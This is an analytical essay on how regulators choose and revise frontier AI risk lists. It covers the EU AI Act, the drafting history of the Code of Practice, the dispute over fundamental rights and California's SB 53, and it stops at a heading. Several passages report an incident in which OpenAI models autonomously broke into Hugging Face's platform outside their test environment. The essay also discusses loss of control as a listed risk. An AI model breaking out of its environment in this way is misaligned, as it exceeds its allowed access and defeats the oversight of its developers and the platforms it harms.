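# How regulators should build and revise lists of frontier model risks

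## What is a list of frontier model risks for?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about chemistry, and that other companies can build it into their own products. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute (the amount of computation used to train it) when it came out, so the threshold rises as companies train larger models.

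Laws on frontier models name certain risks that a provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market, must assess. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet the Act's duties, specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To judge whether those four were the right choice, and whether to add a fifth, it helps to know what the list is for and what kind of thing goes on it.

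A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet on food safety, gives the example of salmonella in an egg. Eating the egg raw carries a high risk of food poisoning, but cooking it thoroughly kills the bacteria and makes the risk low. Salmonella is a serious hazard either way, but cooking reduces exposure to it. EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the EU's food safety agency, equates risk with likelihood alone, whereas the legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes severity. Severity matters a good deal for frontier models because many of the harms that worry regulators are unlikely in any given year but would be enormous if they happened.

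A model's detailed knowledge of pathogens is a hazard in this sense. The size of the risk depends on who can use the model, how easily those users can remove its safeguards, and how much of the remaining work they can do without it. A regulator could list either hazards or risks. An entry for a hazard stays correct however well providers control the hazard, as in cancer classification, but an entry for a risk should lapse once the risk becomes small.

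### What a list can do

The most consequential use of a list is to trigger legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has had the power to demand information from providers, obtain access to their models and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company facing fines that large can fairly expect reasons for each entry, and wording precise enough to tell whether it has complied. So the evidence for each entry should be strong enough to survive a challenge. It should describe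 how a model's capability could lead to a large harm, and include some measurement suggesting that current models, or their likely successors, are capable enough to contribute to the harm in that way.

A list also directs testing effort, which is scarce. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, each risk a provider identifies requires its own scenarios, model evaluations, estimate of probability and severity, and monitoring after release. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and calls for evaluators with something like a doctorate or three years' work in the field. It also makes an exception for providers who search for a qualified outside evaluator and fail to find one, which suggests that there are few such people.

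A risk should need less evidence to be listed when the list is used to direct tests, because the tests produce the evidence. If regulators required proof of a risk before anybody tested for it, the least-studied hazards would go untested. A plausible mechanism and a severe outcome should be enough to justify an initial test, and the main constraint is specialists' time, which they could spend on other work. The Code partly supports this approach. Its recital on the precautionary principle covers risks for which the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment, and signatories accept under it that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks.

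The public also reads these lists to learn what the dangers are. For these readers, the right standard for including a hazard depends mostly on labelling. A regulator can list a poorly evidenced hazard without misleading anybody if the entry states how thin the evidence is. If the entry gives only a name, next to well-documented hazards, readers will take it for a finding. The public version can also differ from the working one. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave the Code's four risks as examples and added threats to fundamental rights. A reader of that announcement would count five specified risks, but the Code specifies only four and treats fundamental rights as a broad type of risk that providers must consider.

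A single list used for all these purposes will serve some of them badly. If regulators list hazards on the limited evidence that justifies testing, companies take on legal duties over speculative hazards. If they wait for evidence strong enough to justify fines, nobody has to examine a hazard until that evidence turns up from somewhere else. The conflict is milder in the EU than it might be, because listing a risk mainly obliges providers to investigate it, and they may release a model if their tests show an acceptable level of risk. But investigation is expensive, and providers can be fined for failing to do it properly.

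### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act sets the legal test for systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, security or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The Code treats these as three essential characteristics, each of which excludes some risks.

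High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The first test therefore depends on what the best models can do at the time. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises this circularity as "recursive". The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter regarded this test as the core of the definition and assumed it would limit the duties to about 5 to 15 providers.

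Read literally, a definition limited to risks specific to the most advanced models could lead a regulator to delist a risk just as it became widespread. If only the two best models can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the risk is specific to the frontier. If fifty cheap models can do the same two years later, the danger has probably grown, since far more people can reach a model that helps. Yet the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, so it arguably falls outside the definition.

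Other parts of the Act weigh against that reading. Under *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, considers risks such as model bias that become relevant when many people use a model. It is hard to say whether such risks are "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

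Harm to health, security or rights can satisfy the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market, even though the requirement sounds commercial. The harm need not have happened yet if it is reasonably foreseeable. The definition gives no figure for "significant", whether in deaths, euros or users.

The value chain is the sequence of companies that take a model, build it into products and supply those products to others. A flaw in one widely used model can reappear in every product built on that model. A harm confined to one hospital's badly configured chatbot would fail this last test, even if it was grave for the patients.

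The definition in Article 3(65) includes probability only through the word "risk" and sets no threshold. Two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe belongs on the list. Carey argues that the concept is a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that others, including the providers who help draft the Code, make the real decisions about what it covers. This seems to describe the definition accurately, though any definition loose enough to cover unfamiliar harms would leave some decisions for later.

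### Listing risks and listing models

The Act has a separate test for which models fall under the systemic-risk rules, based mainly on training compute. Article 51, as published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts.

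The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and may argue that its model, as an exception, presents no systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish the list of models and keep it current.

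According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model's full capabilities may be better understood only after its release, and training compute is one way to approximate them, which the Commission should adjust and supplement over time. This approximation is becoming outdated. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long overtaken, at about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The Code's chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a think-tank paper, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Carey points out that the threshold could also miss risky models, since a model below it could pose a systemic risk if somebody integrated it into critical infrastructure.

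These complaints are about who has to look for risks, and they don't affect which risks are worth looking for. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, fewer companies would have to test whether their models help with biological weapons, but the case for running that test on a capable model would be just as strong.

### Closed lists, open lists and open categories

Lists also differ in how they treat what they leave out. A closed list covers only its entries. For example, Annex III of the AI Act names eight areas of use that can make an AI system "high-risk", including biometrics, employment and law enforcement, all of which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). Companies can read the annex and tell fairly well whether it covers their systems. However, an unforeseen use stays outside the list until somebody amends it. The European Commission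 has to check every year whether the annex needs changes.

An open list gives examples of risks without excluding others. Under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. A provider learns little from such a list about what to do with an unlisted hazard.

The Code names four risks and includes an open category for others. Providers that sign it must assess the four named risks. They must also compile a list of other risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, working from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole), then analyse those risks and identify which ones qualify as systemic. This gives providers a duty to search for unnamed risks, which a list of examples would not do, but they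 also bear the cost of addressing any they find.

Critics noticed this early. Carey expects providers to favour risks that technical methods can quantify, and observes that drafts of the Code had already moved fundamental rights out of the group of risks that every provider must consider. Theodoros Karathanasis, in a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, asks whether providers will exploit the vagueness of "high-impact" and "significant impact". A provider might, for example, concede that a risk is serious but deny that it is systemic. How well an open category works therefore depends on whether the people who apply it are willing to identify risks, or a regulator is willing to check.

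### The two errors, and the pull of attention

A regulator can list a minor risk or omit a major one. The costs land on different people.

A needless entry first burdens providers, who have to run evaluations, hire outside testers and write reports. It also affects the public, because specialists who spend four weeks measuring a trivial danger have less time to test for serious ones. Users can lose out too if providers respond to a listing by blocking a whole subject. The Code appears to guard against this by encouraging safeguards against biological misuse that do not unduly reduce a model's value to biomedicine.

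When the list omits a major risk, the provider saves money, at least until something goes wrong. The people who would be harmed do not know beforehand who they are, so they send nobody to a consultation. Providers know what a listing would cost them, and they take part in the drafting. A regulator is therefore likely to hear about needless entries early and often, and about omissions only after the damage. The damage may also be permanent, whereas a regulator can remove a needless entry after a few uneventful rounds of tests. This is a reason to lean towards listing a risk when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, but only up to a point, because the same small pool of testers has to cover every entry.

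Officials also feel the opposite pressure, to add risks, because nobody wants to have left off the one that everybody was talking about. This pressure comes from a risk's salience, meaning how much attention it receives, whatever its size.

Public attention to a risk can be useful evidence about it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had autonomously broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. In its announcement at the start of August, the European Commission said that the AI Act's rules also address risks that "have recently drawn public attention", and gave European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control as examples. An actual intrusion should raise anyone's estimate of the chance of another, and a regulator who ignored it because it was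 in the news would be discarding evidence.

The same episode shows how attention can mislead. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the risk would have been just as large, but far fewer people would have been discussing it. Attention also depends on whether there is a single dramatic event to report, and a harm that builds up slowly over millions of conversations gives journalists much less to write about. The hundredth article about an intrusion makes the risk more prominent without adding to the evidence in the first. A regulator can reasonably treat a burst of attention as a reason to look, and then ask whether its cause changes the estimate of the risk's probability or severity. The July intrusion changes that estimate, but a popular film about a rogue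 AI would not.

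## How did the EU settle on four specified risks?

The AI Act defines systemic risk and gives examples in Recital 110, but has no fixed list of systemic risks that every provider must assess. Under Article 56, the Code of Practice is meant to identify the type, nature and sources of these risks. In autumn 2024 the AI Office appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says in its opening statement that they were chosen for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. Nine of the thirteen led the three groups that dealt with systemic risk.

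About 1,000 stakeholders from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and governments took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft drew 354, and a survey on the second draft drew 336.

Comments on the first draft were due on 28 November 2024 and the second draft came out on 19 December, so the chairs had three weeks to read 354 submissions and rewrite the text. Participants then had until 15 January, over the Christmas holidays, to respond. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and the technical knowledge needed to follow it a barrier.

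### From six risks to four

The table shows how each of the four versions classified the main entries. "Mandatory" means every signatory had to assess the risk. "To consider" means signatories had to consider whether their model posed it as a systemic risk, and "optional" means they could disregard it.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
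| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | To consider |
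| Privacy violations | Optional | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Child sexual abuse material | Open question | To consider | Optional | To consider |

All four risks on the final list were in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Later versions added no mandatory risks and changed the list only by merging, demoting and rewording entries.

Automated AI research means using models to speed up the development of further models. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly released models, responded to the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024), objecting that this was at most a factor contributing to other risks. In the second draft, the chairs made it an example under loss of human oversight and explained that a capability is not a risk in itself. That seems right, because faster AI research harms nobody directly. It belongs on the list only because it might lead to other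 problems, such as models that nobody understands well enough to control. The final text treats automated AI research as a capability to watch for and mentions it again in the definition of loss of control.

The March 2025 draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, a critique of that draft by Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), notes that it also relabelled a second group of risks from "additional" to "optional". Providers had to define risk tiers (levels of risk that call for particular safeguards, including one level that is unacceptable) only for the mandatory risks. A provider could therefore release a model without deciding what level of discrimination would be unacceptable.

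The surviving entries also changed in scope. In November 2024 cyber offence covered the discovery or exploitation of vulnerabilities in general, but from December it required large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The CBRN entry at first covered weapons attacks and later included accidents too. The manipulation entry narrowed the most. Its first version included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", so it arguably covered a chatbot that makes everybody's essays sound alike. The final version, in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers only the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

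In the second draft of the Code, the AI Office suggested in a note that the list might fit better in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those who do not sign. The list stayed in the Code. A provider that refuses to sign must still assess systemic risks under the Act, but it has not agreed that these four are among them. Only one of the largest companies had refused to sign by September 2025, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

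### The second draft's criteria

In the first draft, from November, the chairs listed six systemic risks and, on the next page, asked participants what criteria they should use to decide whether a risk is systemic. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out ten "considerations" that the chairs said they had used to choose the risks. All five risks in that draft came from the November list, so the criteria look at least partly like an explanation of choices already made. The chairs may have been applying them informally from the start, but outsiders could not check because the draft does not weight the considerations or show how each risk measured up against them.

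Three considerations repeat tests from the legal definition: high-impact capabilities, significant impact, and reach or harm to the public. The last two concern the size of the harm, so they are relevant to how large a risk is, but they set no threshold. The first limits the list to risks that the most advanced models add. It tests whether this part of the Act is suited to a given risk, and even a very large risk can fail it.

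The next four describe the nature of a risk:

- High velocity means that harm can arrive faster than anybody can respond. This is a reasonable guide to severity, because a slow response lets the same event do more damage.
- Compounding or cascading risks set off further harms, as when an attack on a power grid shuts down hospitals. This also tracks severity.
- Irreversibility tracks severity too, and it matters more here than in most areas of regulation, since a regulator cannot learn from a permanent mistake and do better next time.
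- Asymmetric impact means that a few people or events can do great damage. This bears on probability as well, because far more people could carry out an attack that needs one person than an attack that needs a government.

These four favour sudden catastrophes over harms that accumulate. Discrimination by a widely used model would probably build up over millions of small decisions, and it scores low on velocity and asymmetry however many people it affects. Probability hardly features in the list. Under the draft's preamble, signatories who are in doubt should interpret the list in light of each risk's severity and probability, but a risk could satisfy all seven considerations and still be extremely unlikely.

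The last three considerations, which the chairs called "practice-oriented", have a weaker connection to the size of a risk.

"Coverage" means whether major international frameworks already recognise the risk. The draft gives four examples: the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, an interim report from a United Nations advisory body, and a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Coverage measures the attention of experts and officials, which is better evidence than the number of newspaper articles. The drafters also had a legal reason to use it, since Article 56 requires them to take international approaches into account. But the four frameworks are not four independent judgements. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired one of the Code's working groups and also led the scientific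 report. A newly discovered hazard will also be missing from each framework until its next revision.

Coverage in international frameworks doesn't explain the final list very well either. Discrimination lost its place even though, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out, the Hiroshima code names harmful bias, discrimination and privacy violations, and the 2025 edition of the scientific report also discusses bias and privacy.

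A risk is "assessable at the level of model providers" if methods for assessing it exist or can reasonably be developed, and the provider is in a position to use them. This test has a good rationale, since a duty to measure something nobody knows how to measure will mostly produce paperwork. But a risk does not get smaller because it is hard to measure, so the test favours risks that are convenient to assess, whatever their size. It also counts against harms that depend on how other companies use a model, because the provider may never see that use.

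A risk meets the "established practice" test if existing work has shown that aspects of it can be assessed. That work can come from providers, so the test favours risks that AI companies have already chosen to study. Hugging Face saw this problem in the first draft. Several large developers had published safety strategies on the same topics, and it was reasonable to assume they would accept those topics more readily than others. The test is also hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle, which the same draft contains, because a hazard that nobody has studied cannot have an established practice.

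The final text keeps the seven considerations based on the law and on the nature of risks, and drops all three practical ones. It restores a part of the legal definition that the second draft left out, that the impact can spread across the value chain. It also adds two characteristics to the four above, that a risk grows with a model's capabilities and that it grows with a model's reach. The only remnant of "coverage" is a phrase about taking international approaches into account. Dropping the practical considerations is an improvement for future entries, because a new hazard no longer has to be well known or well studied to qualify. But the four entries that the chairs had chosen partly on those grounds stayed on the list, and nobody published a new assessment of them under the shorter list of criteria.

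### How the final version works

Measure 2.1 of the Code gives signatories two routes to identifying a systemic risk, and they must follow both. The short one is Appendix 1.4, which contains the four specified risks. Every signatory treats these as systemic risks of its model without having to decide whether they qualify. Their definitions are fairly demanding:

- CBRN risks include significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
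- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence has the same two tests as CBRN, lower barriers or greater impact, applied to large-scale and sophisticated attacks.
- Harmful manipulation includes significantly better persuasion, deception or personal targeting, particularly over long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect it.

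The longer route uses the other three parts of the appendix. One example is a model that flatters its users and agrees with whatever they say. Torchio and Goodger mention cases in which conversations with such models led to delusions and self-harm. The provider starts from the five broad types of risk in Appendix 1.1. The Code gives examples of these that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to public mental health, so the provider should put this risk on its list of candidates. To compile the list, it also considers serious incidents and near misses, monitoring of its own and similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. The AI Office can therefore bring a new risk to every signatory's attention without amending the Code.

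The provider then analyses the candidate using two appendices. Appendix 1.2 contains the essential and contributing characteristics described above. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: fourteen capabilities, ten propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves, such as bias or making things up) and thirteen features of how people release and use the model. For the flattering model, the relevant sources might be its ability to persuade and its number of users. Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is systemic. If so, the provider has to write scenarios for the risk and analyse it, as it would for the four specified risks; otherwise the process ends.

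The first essential characteristic is the weak point in this example, because a provider could argue that older and less capable models also flatter people, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider might be right, and a widespread harm would still go unassessed. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final text for no longer distinguishing between tiers of systemic risk, but their praise seems too generous. A signatory must assess the four specified risks regardless of its own view of them, while any other risk must first pass a test that the signatory applies to its own product.

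The longer route is still much stronger than it was in the third draft. Signatories must now carry out the search, whereas the March 2025 draft let them treat the whole second list as material for "potential consideration". The final text also expands the inventory of sources to include capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

### Industry influence

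Providers had their own workshops with the chairs throughout the drafting, in addition to the working groups open to everybody. In March 2025 the European Commission announced further workshops for providers and EU government representatives, and said the chairs also planned to invite civil society and companies that build on the models to extra sessions. A civil society workshop took place later that month.

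Critics thought providers had too much access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process using interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". As the Code neared completion, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* complained that a few American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. According to Torchio and Goodger, experts in the working groups said the Commission had become markedly less open from around the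 third draft.

The chairs pointed to their independence and to the range of people they had consulted. In a statement published with the final text of the European Commission's safety chapter, they described several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, as well as "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They had earlier defended the third draft more directly in an explainer on their website. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and other organisations and individuals, quotes that explainer. In it, the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. They were conceding that existing industry practice shaped the text, and arguing that it was a sensible place to start.

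It is difficult to tell how far lobbying changed the list. The four remaining risks were all in the first draft, before Meta attacked the second, so pressure on the later drafts cannot explain why they were included. It could explain why discrimination was removed, since the timing fits, but the chairs' legal argument, discussed below, would have led to the same result without any lobbying. Companies also wanted different things. Hugging Face asked the chairs to move three of the four risks to the optional list, but they moved none.

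The more general problem is that the Code is voluntary. The signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Large providers can embarrass the Commission by threatening not to sign, as several did, while human rights groups have no equivalent threat because nobody needs their signatures. The political climate also strengthened the companies' position. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, says the Commission had shifted its focus towards competitiveness since the Act's adoption, with a plan in April 2025 that promised to cut red tape. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers worried the EU was considering weaker rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

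Torchio and Goodger criticise many of these concessions but conclude that the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully. The two judgements are compatible, because a regulator can consult a thousand people and still give the most weight to the dozen whose agreement it needs.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society groups objected to the list's balance from the beginning. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of theoretical safety risks whose likelihood was unclear. Discrimination was still on the mandatory list at that point, and the dispute became much more intense when the chairs made it optional.

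In their joint letter, the chairs gave three reasons. First, companies already had safety frameworks covering the remaining risks, so building on these would make compliance easier. Second, risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models, so the companies that make those products are better placed to deal with those risks. Third, the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, which, on the chairs' reading, excludes harms that less advanced models cause just as well.

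The first reason is about convenience, and the letter's answer to it is persuasive. Only one of the industry frameworks that the chairs cited set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. Companies may leave a risk out of their frameworks because it is not in their interest to examine it.

The second reason has more to it. Whether a model discriminates in hiring depends partly on how an employer uses it, and the third draft's authors argued that such risks were "better addressed" through the rest of the AI Act and through other EU laws. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) goes through these laws and finds gaps in each:

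- The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to products in certain areas of use. A product built on a frontier model may fall outside them. Where they do apply, the maker must manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own product or by giving users technical information, and it usually cannot retrain somebody else's model.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model provider that runs neither is not covered.
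- The Digital Markets Act applies to a small number of dominant companies and contains no duty to assess risks to rights.
- The General Data Protection Regulation does bear on privacy, but regulators must decide case by case whether a model counts as containing personal data.

CDT also notes a mismatch between the third draft and the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, a provider would have had to report such a harm after it happened without having had to look for it beforehand.

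The third reason, the legal one, is the most important because it would apply even if no other law existed. On 25 March 2025 politicians who had negotiated the Act, including the Parliament's rapporteur and the representative of the Spanish presidency, published a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, rejecting the chairs' interpretation. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues summarise the argument, a risk can be systemic simply because a great many people use the model, even if the risk does not depend on the model's most advanced capabilities. CDT makes the related point that the Act already has a test for which models are powerful enough to regulate. The chairs' reading adds a second test, which lets the provider of a regulated model exclude a risk because it does not stem from what makes that model exceptional.

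The chairs have the better case on the wording of Article 3(65). It requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions reach only afterwards, as one way the impact can be significant. The negotiators know what they meant to agree, but they did not write it clearly into the definition. Recital 110 supports the negotiators by naming harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the possible systemic risks, but a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it.

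Even so, some discrimination might pass the chairs' test, so their reading does not settle whether discrimination belongs on the list. CDT cites research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that larger models could understand the dialect better and yet be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for other groups, at least some harm grows with capability. Research on one dialect is weak support for a mandatory entry covering all large-scale discrimination, but it is enough to show that the chairs should have examined the question empirically. They could have done so by publishing whether discrimination met each of their own criteria.

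The chairs were also not entirely consistent. The second draft defined discrimination as a risk from model "propensities", so it fits poorly with a definition based on capabilities. But loss of control depends on propensities too, since a very capable model that reliably does what people ask poses little risk of escaping their control. The difference is presumably that a model needs strong capabilities to do much damage by resisting control, but not to discriminate. This distinction is fair, and the chairs' decision would have been easier to defend if they had stated it.

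The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. It includes non-discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse material among the examples that signatories must draw upon when they look for other risks, but none of them became a specified risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the specified list barely mentions fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation, which partly overlaps with the Digital Services Act. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to add discrimination at the next revision. Until then, each provider applies the disputed legal test to its own model, and the AI Office decides whether to accept the result.

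### The dispute over evidence

In its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face argued that most of the mandatory risks should not have been on the list. It accepted that cyber offence and discrimination rested on specific models of harm, but called CBRN risks remote and loss of control a speculative notion with no clear definition. It argued that manipulation depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate it in a model alone. The draft also almost entirely missed what Hugging Face considered the most likely source of large-scale harm, which is companies using immature models in important places. Its example was a failure in AI-written code that causes a worldwide outage, like the one a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024.

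Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) repeated the argument after discrimination had come off the list. It now described cyber offence as the only concrete and measurable risk of the four. For biological risks, it cited a study concluding that current language models posed no immediate risk. It found no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in online misinformation, and noted that providers could define both "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that, without agreed methods, large companies can produce evaluations that look relevant, while small developers that rely on openly shared research cannot prove that they have been careful.

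Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this debate, since its platform depends on people releasing open models, and mandatory tests make that more expensive. Its point about small developers is still serious. The chairs answered it in a Q&A published with the third draft, saying they expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, with a lighter process for newcomers with fewer resources. Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building models as good as the best, so the number might not stay that low.

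The chairs cited research to support their concerns about loss of control, but Hugging Face dismissed most of it as the work of companies that profit when their models seem powerful. The Code's precautionary principle is a more general answer to that objection. The two sides disagreed about timing as much as about facts. Hugging Face wanted scientific consensus before a risk became mandatory, while the chairs were willing to act on where the technology seemed to be heading.

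CDT and Hugging Face disagreed about what providers should have to do, but both complained that the list prioritized harms that might happen over harms that were already happening. The Act's definition makes this more likely. If a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, the harms with the longest record will often not qualify, because older models have been causing them for years. The risks that do qualify are more likely to be new, and so to have less evidence behind them.

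Events have since supported the chairs' position on loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform, sixteen months after Hugging Face had compared loss of control to science fiction. The intrusion was far less serious than people permanently losing control of an AI system, but it is a good reason to test for the risk. Hugging Face had proposed leaving loss of control on the optional list at least until the next review, which it expected in two years. If the chairs had agreed, signatories would have had no specific duty to assess the risk when the break-in happened.

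## What have other governments and AI developers put on their lists?

Unlike the EU, which put its four specified risks in a voluntary code, California put its list in a statute, which only the legislature can change. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Most of the law's duties depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk".

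### California's definition

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a provider's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

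- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places its strictest requirements on providers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

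California's numerical thresholds make its definition easier to apply than the AI Act's, which requires a "significant" impact without giving a number. But neither law sets a minimum probability, so a provider that can estimate whether an attack would kill 51 people still has to decide how likely the attack must be before the risk is foreseeable and material.

The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up over many conversations, however many people they affect. Examples include discrimination and the delusions that some flattering chatbots have encouraged. The three pathways also exclude some sudden disasters. Hugging Face's example of a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code would be a single incident and might well cost over $1 billion, but it would not qualify because a coding mistake is not a weapon, an attack, a crime or an escape from control.

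California also treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. Its definition covers a model that helps a person with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. A gang that used a model to write better malware, then directed the attack itself, would apparently fall outside the definition, even if it shut down every hospital in Los Angeles. The EU's entry on cyber offence would cover that gang, because it includes lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The size of the harm does not seem to justify California's distinction.

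The statute makes three exceptions. One is for information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). This is a sensible way to count only what AI adds. It also avoids a problem with the EU's definition, under which a risk may stop being "specific" to frontier models once many cheap models share it. In California, a provider cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives out the same information.

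Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt, regardless of how dangerous it is. The remaining exception covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The threshold in the definition fell as the bill went through the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100 people, and Assembly staff recorded 50 in September 2025. The change probably makes little difference to which risks count, because a biological attack that could kill 60 people could usually kill 600. An earlier change was more important. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, ended its list with an open category for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such category, so it does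 not require providers to look for new kinds of catastrophe.

### What state officials can update

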